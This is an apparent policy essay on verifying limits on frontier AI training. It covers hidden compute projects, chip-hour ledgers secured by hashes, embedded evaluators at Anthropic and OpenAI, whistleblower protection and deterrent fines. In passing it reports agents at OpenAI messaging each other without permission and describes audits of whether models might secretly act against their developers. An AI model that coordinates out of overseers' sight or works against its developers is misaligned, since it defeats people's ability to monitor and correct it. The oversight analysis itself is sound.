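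Members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects while they were writing, and they still describe the uncertainty as substantial. They have asked other researchers to improve the analysis and suggest further ways to prevent or detect such projects. They consider hidden projects much more worrying if the agreement starts late, after AI systems have begun to do much of the work of AI research.

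The 98.5 percent figure depends on two governments opening their records and sites to each other. Without that help, Epoch AI has located sites with about 46 percent of the world's capacity, so an authority acting alone would probably find much less than the scenario assumes.

### Could a small hidden project matter?

*AI 2040* argues that a hidden project would fall behind because computing capacity drives progress. In its example, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, which gives the open projects about 200 times as much capacity as the secret one. This is a good argument if the danger is that one country will overtake everyone else.

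The hidden project would still be very large by today's standards. With 500,000 H100s at 35 percent utilization, it could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, 15 times California's threshold. If a model of that scale can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, its owner could do harm without being ahead of anyone. Whether the hidden 1.5 percent is tolerable depends on whether the rule is meant to prevent a decisive lead or to prevent anyone from having a certain capability.

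A small site with 1,000 H100s could match DeepSeek-R1's training computation in a few months. With today's methods that would not achieve much, since anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1. A small site becomes dangerous if somebody finds a way to train far better models with the same computation.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centers would not prevent this. Another replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing, so a small group would be unlikely to make such a discovery. The plan tries to slow research on algorithms, but it lets the world's stock of chips keep growing, so a breakthrough that escaped the controls would have more hardware to run on. Alexander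 accepts part of the objection, writing that once someone can train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns, agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few machines.

The first reader proposed restricting what AI researchers may publish or tell each other, as governments have done with nuclear weapons. One of the scenario's authors answered that this could have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Such restrictions would also be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because researchers can share an idea without buying anything.

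## Training records and how auditors check them

Meters and inspectors can show what a data center is doing now, but an auditor needs records to find out what a developer trained in the past. The developer produces nearly all of these records, so the auditor has to compare ones that different people and machines made for different purposes. A false entry in one record will often conflict with another.

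### What the records have to contain

The basic record is a ledger that assigns each chip-hour (one chip available for one hour) to a job, a repair or idle time. Large clusters already use software called a scheduler to decide which job gets which chips, so most of the ledger can come from its logs. Each job's entry needs its start and end times, the account that launched it, and the chips' serial numbers, which the auditor can look up in the chip registry.

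For each training job, the auditor also needs the run configuration, the settings file the developer used to start it. This gives the number of parameters and training tokens, so the auditor can estimate the computation with the European Commission's formula and compare it with the chip-hours. It also shows whether the job started from scratch or continued from an earlier model. Developers save versions of a model during training in case the run crashes. If the ledger shows a 60-day run but the saved versions span only 40 days, the auditor can ask the developer to explain the difference. The saved versions also make recomputation possible.

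The data records should list the data sets in the run and name any model that generated artificial data, because the EU usually counts the computation used to generate it as training computation. Test results need to state the date, the exact version tested and which safeguards were switched on. The auditor also needs to know who approved the run, and who allowed staff to start using the model and when, because any duties on internal deployment start then.

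In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues propose that inspectors combine audits of documents and training transcripts with staff interviews and possibly code reviews. They also think data center inspections will probably reveal an unauthorized training run only if the chips log their own activity. Without such chips, the records come from software that the developer controls.

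### Showing that nobody has changed a record

A developer under investigation could alter its old training records. An authority can detect this if the developer sent it a hash of the records when creating them.

Each night, the developer's software would compute the hash of that day's records and send it to the authority, which would store it with the date. The records would stay with the developer. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, so a year of daily hashes takes up about 23 kilobytes. If an auditor later asked for the records of 3 March, the auditor would compute their hash again and compare it with the stored one. A match would indicate that the records hadn't changed since the hash was sent, because nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its hash.

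The developer can also reveal one record without revealing the others. Its software hashes each record separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one code is left, and sends that code to the authority. With a million records, the developer needs to supply only about 20 other hashes to prove that a particular record belongs to the set. Someone who held the hash of a short entry, such as a chip-hour total, could try every likely value until one matched. Adding a long random string to each record before hashing prevents this.

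A matching hash proves that the record existed in that form when the hash was lodged, but the record may have been false to begin with. A developer that lodges hashes daily has to falsify a record the same day, before it knows which bills and meter readings an auditor will compare with the ledger, whereas one that lodges a single hash at the end of the year has time to make all its records agree.

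### Reconciling 108 million chip-hours

Suppose a developer has 50,000 H100s and an auditor examines 90 days of records. The chips were available for 50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million chip-hours. The table shows an invented ledger for those 90 days.

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Share | What the auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared pretraining run | 54.0 | 50% | Run configuration and saved versions |
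| Post-training and artificial data | 16.2 | 15% | Data records |
| Running models for customers | 15.1 | 14% | Customer bills |
| Experiments and tests | 6.5 | 6% | Configurations of the largest jobs |
| Repairs and idle time | 5.4 | 5% | Repair records and power readings |
| No explanation | 10.8 | 10% | |

The unexplained 10.8 million chip-hours are equivalent to 5,000 chips working for the whole period. At 35 percent utilization, they are enough for

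10.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the EU threshold. The gap may have an innocent cause, such as a network fault that left thousands of chips waiting. Power readings can help the auditor check this.

At the same utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7.9 million chip-hours, or 7 percent of this ledger. But a developer hiding a run might use its chips more efficiently. At 50 percent utilization, the run would need 5 percent of the ledger's chip-hours, and also training in 8-bit numbers would reduce that to less than 3 percent. To rule out a hidden run above the EU threshold, the auditor would therefore have to account for at least 97 percent of the cluster's time.

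How accurate the records must be depends heavily on the threshold. At 35 percent utilization, a ban at 10^24 FLOP, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would require records accurate to 0.7 percent, which even an honest company may be unable to keep. A run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take 73 percent of the cluster's time, so an auditor would hardly need records to notice it.

Auditors also have to add up small gaps from quarter to quarter. An unexplained 2 percent in one quarter is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25, but the same gap every quarter for a year totals 1.1 × 10^25. A declared run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP needs even closer attention, because another 0.7 percent or so of one quarter's chip-hours would take it over the threshold.

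A developer that mislabels a run leaves no gap in the records. In the table, experiments and tests alone took enough chip-hours for about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditor can sort these jobs by size and read the configurations of the largest. A developer could still split one run into hundreds of small jobs, so the auditor should also check whether jobs start from weights saved by an earlier job.

### What the law requires

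Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the required contents, including the design of the training process, the data, the computation used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models released openly under a free license are exempt unless they present systemic risk.

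The Code of Practice adds a standard form for this information. Companies that sign the Code agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, and to protect it from unintended changes. Neither the Act nor the Code requires them to deposit hashes, which would protect the documentation from deliberate changes.

The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. A request can give an auditor a starting point, but the standard documentation would not be enough for the reconciliation above. That documentation describes one model and can give the model's computation as a single total, while the ledger covers everything a cluster did. A model that the developer never put on the market might have no documentation at all.

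Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If an audit covered a year of a 50,000-chip cluster running at 35 percent utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP would account for only 1.8 percent of the compute in the ledger, so annual records would need to be much more precise than quarterly ones. California's registry can help an authority find auditors, but it does not give those auditors access to a developer's records.

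*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill before Congress. Developers would periodically have to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The department would learn much more than it does now, but it would see the companies' own conclusions rather than their records.

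### Audits at intervals

METR has carried out something close to a periodic audit, assessing whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

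In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report, which argued that using Anthropic's models to automate research posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR later updated its review to anticipate changes to the public report, which it expected Anthropic to make. This suggests that an outside reviewer can get a company to correct its account.

Periodic audits can find problems late. METR's assessment period ended on 16 March, and in late May OpenAI's team first noticed its agents exchanging messages without permission. An auditor who returned a year later could have found the incident in the records, if someone had kept them and the auditor knew where to look. The delay matters less for a chip-hour ledger if the developer has lodged hashes of the entries, because an auditor can then detect later changes. But an audit after a training run ends can't stop the run.

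### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei compared these evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. The firm adds that a company can take this step without an agreement among competitors that might violate antitrust law.

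The evaluation organization Apollo Research argues for the arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo notes that tests of a final version would have missed the Hugging Face attack. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and that nobody can test those procedures by sending prompts to the finished product. Apollo does this work itself and would benefit from more demand for it, but the events of July support its argument.

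The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. The parties also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work.

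Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover.

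OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. The table compares the two companies' arrangements, leaving out Accenture, whose work for Anthropic is at an early stage.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
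| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Agreed claims, models and dates; approved staff only |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training | Six weeks; approved models, documents and staff |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

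Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners, since nobody forced the company to do this, but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), noting that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

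Anthropic has gone further so far. Its evaluators started work in October, and by mid-November METR had published a report on how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its model development. NPR reports that the findings prompted calls for new regulation. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and then publish two reports. The team would not finish its work there until mid-March 2027 even if it started on the day of the announcement.

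These evaluators may be well placed to notice a violation of a training rule, but none of OpenAI's announced assignments involves reconciling chip-hours. Apollo's proposed method could include it. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Someone with the ledger and the registry could test a claim such as "We trained nothing above 10^25 FLOP this year."

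### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September commits them to less than Amodei and Altman had promised. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them too, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

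The accord covers the training stage, which is unusual for an American measure, but it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine, so two audits that both satisfy the accord may have little in common. The companies are to develop standards together in regular meetings.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four pilots as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The signatories' December promise to hire auditors by the end of the year suggests that some still had none.

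### Chips that are not in the books

An auditor can reconcile a ledger perfectly and still miss a violation if the ledger omits some chips. If the developer in the example owns 55,000 H100s but lists 50,000, the 5,000 missing chips can do the same 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP as the 10 percent gap without creating a discrepancy in the ledger. Auditors must therefore get the number of chips from the registry, the chip seller or a physical count. They should also look for payments to cloud companies, because rented chips don't appear in an inventory of the developer's own buildings.

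### What the auditor gets to see

A company can also give an honest auditor a misleading selection of material. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This right is valuable, but readers still won't know what the missing evidence would have shown.

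Auditors are also limited by time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days at OpenAI at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

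*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, in Global Security Mag, quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Some arithmetic supports him. If six people each read 100 records of agents' behavior a day for 60 working days, they read 36,000, whereas OpenAI had billions of runs to search. If one record in 100,000 shows a serious failure, a random selection of 36,000 has only a 30 percent chance of including one, assuming the readers recognize it.

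Checking a ledger takes fewer people, because a few large jobs account for most of the computation. If the developer has filed a hash of each day's records, the auditor can pick days at random and require the records for those days. The developer can't substitute more favorable records or deny that the originals existed.

### Who pays the auditor

At present, the company being evaluated chooses its evaluators and sometimes pays them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since their December 2025 partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have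 other significant business with the companies they assess.

Goodfire's position is also awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

Nonprofits that raise their own money avoid part of this problem, but they still depend on the company for access, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*).

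An authority could charge every covered developer a fee, appoint the auditors itself and move them between companies every few years. Developers would still pay for the audits, but auditors could report a gap in the ledger without risking their next contract.

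## Insiders who report violations

An auditor can find discrepancies in a developer's chip ledger, but the engineers who ran the jobs know what the chips were doing. They may also know of violations that create no discrepancy, such as a training run recorded as hundreds of small experiments. A technician can report a one-megawatt site that satellites are unlikely to detect.

Baker and colleagues point out that such reports also make the technical checks harder to defeat. Someone who wants to tamper with a chip or a meter usually needs help, and each helper could report the tampering. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told them that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because such a change needs several layers of approval.

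### Who would know about an unreported run

The table adapts Baker and colleagues' list of the staff who would have information about each kind of violation.

| Violation | Staff who would probably know |
|---|---|
| False declaration about a declared project | Researchers and engineers on the project, managers or officials who ordered the deception, anyone who helped to mislead inspectors |
| Undeclared work in a declared data center | Researchers and engineers on the hidden work, the people who ordered it, staff who run the cluster |
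| Undeclared data center | Researchers, engineers and managers, builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and power, finance and legal staff |

A secret data center is the hardest of these for an outsider to see, but it involves the most kinds of staff.

Developers' papers show roughly how many people work on a large AI model. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, 85 of them "core". Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. The companies count contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out most data center and supplier staff.

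### The chance of at least one report

Suppose that n people know about a violation, that each has the same probability q of reporting it in a given year, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

| People who know | q = 0.1% | q = 0.5% | q = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 85 | 8% | 35% | 82% |
| 287 | 25% | 76% | 99.7% |
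| 500 | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |

If each person who knows about a violation has a 0.5 percent chance (q) of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 such people (n) has a 92 percent chance of exposure that year, and a project with 20 has about a 10 percent chance. When q is small, the chance of exposure depends almost entirely on n × q, so doubling the number of people who know has about the same effect as doubling each person's chance of reporting.

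Nobody has measured q for AI staff, and some of the model's assumptions are generous. One is that staff have a full year to report, but a developer with enough chips can finish a very large training run in 100 days. In that time, the same 500 people have only about a 50 percent chance of producing a report, and 20 people have less than a 3 percent chance. A later report can still lead to a penalty or stop the developer from using the trained AI model, but it can't prevent the training.

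The model also assumes that people decide independently. In practice, colleagues hear the same reassurances from managers and face the same threats. Suppose staff at half of all companies would never report, while at the other half each person has a 1 percent chance of doing so. The average chance per person is still 0.5 percent, but the chance that at least one of 500 people at a company reports falls from 92 percent to about 50 percent.

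Insiders also have to recognize a violation before they can report it. An engineer may know that a run used 20,000 chips but not that the company declared 8,000. If only 20 of the 500 people on a project have seen the declaration, the number who could recognize the violation is closer to 20 than to 500. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. The employer would load the information onto a computer in a supervised room, where the employee could read it but neither the employer's representative nor the inspector could see the screen. The inspector would take a hash of the file to check that the employee saw the same declaration that the authority received.

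Even staff who see a problem might not tell anyone outside the company. When an OpenAI team noticed an agent misbehaving in late May 2026, no rule clearly required the team or the company to tell anyone.

### Thirty people who did report

Whether people report also depends on what they expect to happen to them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happened to earlier whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing they usually know about from their work. It uses 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, span 15 industries and mostly come from the United States. Where the sources didn't settle a point, the paper gives a range.

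At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported, and about 80 percent of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 percent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive, although only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

Between 57 and 67 percent of the insiders suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly fired 20 to 30 percent, and at least four people received death threats. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified.

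At least two-thirds of the insiders made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for wrongdoing that typically lasted about three years, but it could easily be too late for a 100-day training run. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization, though at least 83 percent of the insiders had gone outside it by their final report. An authority may therefore hear about a violation only after managers have had a chance to explain it away or hide it.

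Everyone in the sample reported, so the study can't show what separates these people from colleagues who kept quiet. Fear of retaliation was present in at least 43 percent of the cases, but all of those people reported anyway. Fear may silence most people who discover wrongdoing, and they would be missing from the data. For the same reason, nobody can use the study to estimate q. Beri and Baker collected some information about silent colleagues, but it was too sparse to publish. They think the low rate of anonymity is partly due to sampling famous cases, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous.

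Their advice for an AI whistleblower office is to:

- pay a share of the penalty as a reward, with penalties high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law
- forbid retaliation and offer witness protection to people who receive violent threats
- accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or a secure website, and protect the office's own computers
- hire enough staff to process reports, publicize the program and earn potential whistleblowers' trust
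- advise people who aren't sure that what they have seen is a violation.

The last of these matters especially for training rules, since an engineer may not know how a regulator counts FLOP. Much of the rest is based on other research or general reasoning, because 30 successful reports can't show which measures would have produced more.

### What the law protects

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but that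 the risks that worried these employees weren't illegal.

A training-stage requirement removes part of this problem. Once the law requires a developer to report a training run, an employee who reveals an unreported one is reporting an illegal act. The employee's protection then depends on where they work.

California's SB 53 protects AI whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards. The law's protections are for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so most engineers and data center staff would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 covers dangers that arise during a model's development as well as after its release. But California doesn't require developers to report training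 runs, so an employee who reveals a secret run may not have revealed a violation.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive requires confidential reporting channels and protects the people who use them from retaliation. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report violations of the Act, as Richter and Kusner (2026) note in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*. A provider's duty to notify the European Commission can begin during training, so the protection should cover an employee who reports that the provider failed to give notice of a training run. Protection is less certain for reports about a model that the developer never intends to sell in Europe, because the Act may not apply to it.

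The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill that Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law during the "development, deployment, or use" of AI. It would also protect those who report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", even if no law forbids what the company is doing, and those who report security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced system.

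The bill would protect reports to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager with the power to act, but it doesn't mention journalists or foreign governments. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. The employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. These rules could help in disputes like one that Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave another reason, which she disputes.

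In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, when the session ends, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Three of the six original sponsors are Democrats, so the change of majority doesn't necessarily end the bill's chances.

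Congress could also weaken California's protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House package would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules. If the package did not protect whistleblowers, some staff could have less protection than they do now.

### Paying for reports

The Senate bill would compensate people who suffer retaliation but would not reward them for reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, does both. A whistleblower whose information leads to a large enough penalty gets 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts total awards since 2010 at more than $2 billion.

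AI staff may have more to lose than most employees. Replacing Kokotajlo's $2 million in equity would require a penalty of about $6.7 million if the reward were 30 percent of the penalty, or $20 million if it were 10 percent. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share than the SEC does unless penalties are high enough to make up for these larger losses. They also warn against a reward as large as the penalty, because the employee and the company could then break the law together and split the reward.

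Rewards attract false reports as well as true ones. The SEC received about 24,980 reports in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Critics estimate that 30 to 50 employees sort these reports, or about 500 to 830 reports each. An AI office would cover far fewer companies, but its staff would need to be able to tell a report of a hidden training run from an ordinary complaint about management. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the authority can independently confirm the report. Some also worry that money might discourage people who would have reported violations on principle. Beri and Baker found the experimental evidence on this conflicting but think the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

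These rewards work only where an authority can collect a penalty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families if a government is hiding the project.

### Reporting under surveillance

An anonymous website is of little use to employees whose employer monitors their screens or controls their computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest private meetings in a building that the verifying authority has secured, perhaps an office near the developer's own. The agreement would require the developer to send relevant employees there regularly. All of them would stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not mark anyone as a whistleblower.

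The visits needn't take much time. If 500 employees each visited for 20 minutes every three months, the meetings would take about 670 hours a year, less than half of one inspector's working time. Meeting every employee in the supply chain would be impractical, since the chip maker TSMC alone has about 100,000. The authority would have to choose the most relevant people and check that the developer hadn't sent substitutes, for example by comparing names with published research and asking technical questions.

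Developers would also need protection, because an employee could give away trade secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on the questions inspectors may ask, and that employees be forbidden to hand over models, data or code. Employees could still describe a violation and say where to look for evidence.

Insiders who speak in a private room may still fear what happens afterward. Baker and colleagues doubt that incentives to report would be enough if a government made a major effort to choose loyal staff and keep them from knowing about each other's work.

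### When an inspection exposes its source

A confidential report can still expose the person who made it. If inspectors arrive a week after an employee contacts them and only six people knew about the problem, the company can narrow its suspects to those six. Richter and Kusner propose choosing which company to inspect partly at random. They set a limit, δ, on how much any one report can change the probability of any sequence of inspections. They prove that seeing the inspections then raises a company's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists by at most δ/2. If the company would otherwise be right 50 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, the inspections can raise that to at most 55 percent. If the same person files three reports, the limit rises to 65 percent.

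One way to do this is a lottery, in which the authority sometimes picks a company at random and otherwise inspects the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that, at the same level of protection, a lottery can hardly do better than chance. With five companies and a δ of 0.1, it would choose the most-reported company at most 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. In their alternative, the authority keeps a running count of reports about each company, adds random noise to the counts and inspects the company with the highest result. This method did much better than the lottery in simulations, and it works best when one company has many more reports than the others.

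A secret training run might produce only one report, and under this method one report can raise the chance of an inspection by no more than δ, which is 10 percentage points in the example. No authority should accept that limit after a credible warning about a dangerous run. The method suits a regulator that receives many complaints about many companies. The United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so an authority could instead visit all of them every few weeks and use a report to decide which records to request at the next visit. Inspectors would have to mix that request with routine ones, because going straight to the right server would also expose the source.

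### Keeping the team small

A developer can reduce the risk that someone reports a violation by telling fewer people about it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about companies that might automate AI research in secret, argues that AI systems will make this easier. A few researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, which can't leave the building and whose every message the company can read. The essay describes such a secret project as somewhat unlikely but plausible.

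In the model, cutting the number of people who know about a violation from 500 to 20 reduces the yearly chance of a report from 92 percent to 10 percent. To restore it to 92 percent, each of the 20 would need about a 12 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, instead of 0.5 percent. Rewards and protection might make people more willing to report, but a 24-fold increase is a lot to expect, especially if the developer chose the 20 for their loyalty.

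Automation does less to reduce the number of people who build and maintain data centers. A run of 10^26 FLOP still takes about 33,000 H100s for 100 days, and electricians, suppliers and security guards would know the site exists, even if they didn't know what it was for. At 10^24 FLOP, which needs about 330 chips, a handful of people could install the equipment themselves. Rules on research are even harder to enforce. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, about half of the new methods used in two leading models came from work on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, too little equipment for any known detection method to find reliably.

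Authorities can make it harder to limit knowledge of a violation to a few loyal people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests requiring written statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no forbidden work is under way or planned. Each of them would have to ask questions or risk signing something false. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this behavior, but the people who did so would also know about the violation.

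An insider also has to be believed. The secrecy essay expects the public to dismiss claims of a dramatic advance because AI companies and their staff make them all the time. One reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal correspondence. But taking documents can be a crime or a breach of contract, and the Senate bill protects only "lawful" acts. If the developer has to file a daily hash of its records, the employee can leave the documents where they are and give the authority a date and a job number. An auditor can then demand that day's records and check them against the hash.

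## Penalties that would deter an unreported training run

By the time an insider or an auditor proves that a developer trained a model without the legally required notice or approval, the developer probably has the model. The penalty therefore matters most as a deterrent to other developers, and an authority can estimate how large it has to be.

### When breaking the rule stops paying

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968, treats breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offense if they expect to benefit more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, a penalty deters when

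probability of punishment × penalty > gain.

The smallest penalty that deters a developer from hiding a training run is the developer's expected gain divided by the probability of being caught. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion expects to gain $500 million by hiding a run. The penalty would have to be at least $500 million, or 2.5% of turnover, if detection were certain, and higher if it were not.

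| Probability of punishment | Smallest fine that deters | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 million | 2.5% |
| 83% | $600 million | 3% |
| 50% | $1 billion | 5% |
| 20% | $2.5 billion | 12.5% |
| 10% | $5 billion | 25% |

A $1 million fine would not deter a developer even if the authority caught every violator, because the developer would still keep $499 million of its $500 million gain. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would deter it only if the chance of punishment were at least 83 percent. In the earlier model of staff reports, a project known to only 20 people had a 10 percent chance of exposure within a year. At that chance, the fine would have to be $5 billion.

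The probability has to cover every step up to the penalty. Becker measures it as the share of offenses that end in a conviction. If an authority detects half of all hidden runs and wins 60 percent of its cases, the probability is 30 percent and the fine has to be about $1.7 billion. Delay also lowers the cost of a fine. If the developer can earn 10 percent a year on its money, a $600 million fine paid three years later costs it about $450 million in today's terms, which is less than the gain.

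A developer's gain from hiding a training run depends on what the rule requires. If the developer only has to send a notice, hiding the run might save $100,000 of paperwork, and a $1 million fine is enough to deter that if the chance of punishment is above 10 percent. If the authority could refuse approval or delay the run for months, a gain of $500 million is more realistic. Penalties for training without approval therefore need to be much higher than penalties for a late notice. An authority can also reduce the gain by keeping notices confidential and deciding applications quickly.

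### The fines in current law

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models who intentionally or negligently break their duties, which include notifying the Commission of a model that meets the compute threshold. The fine can therefore apply to an unreported run. It can be up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

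California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the amount depends on the violation's severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill. Even $10 million would have been only a fiftieth of the gain in the example.

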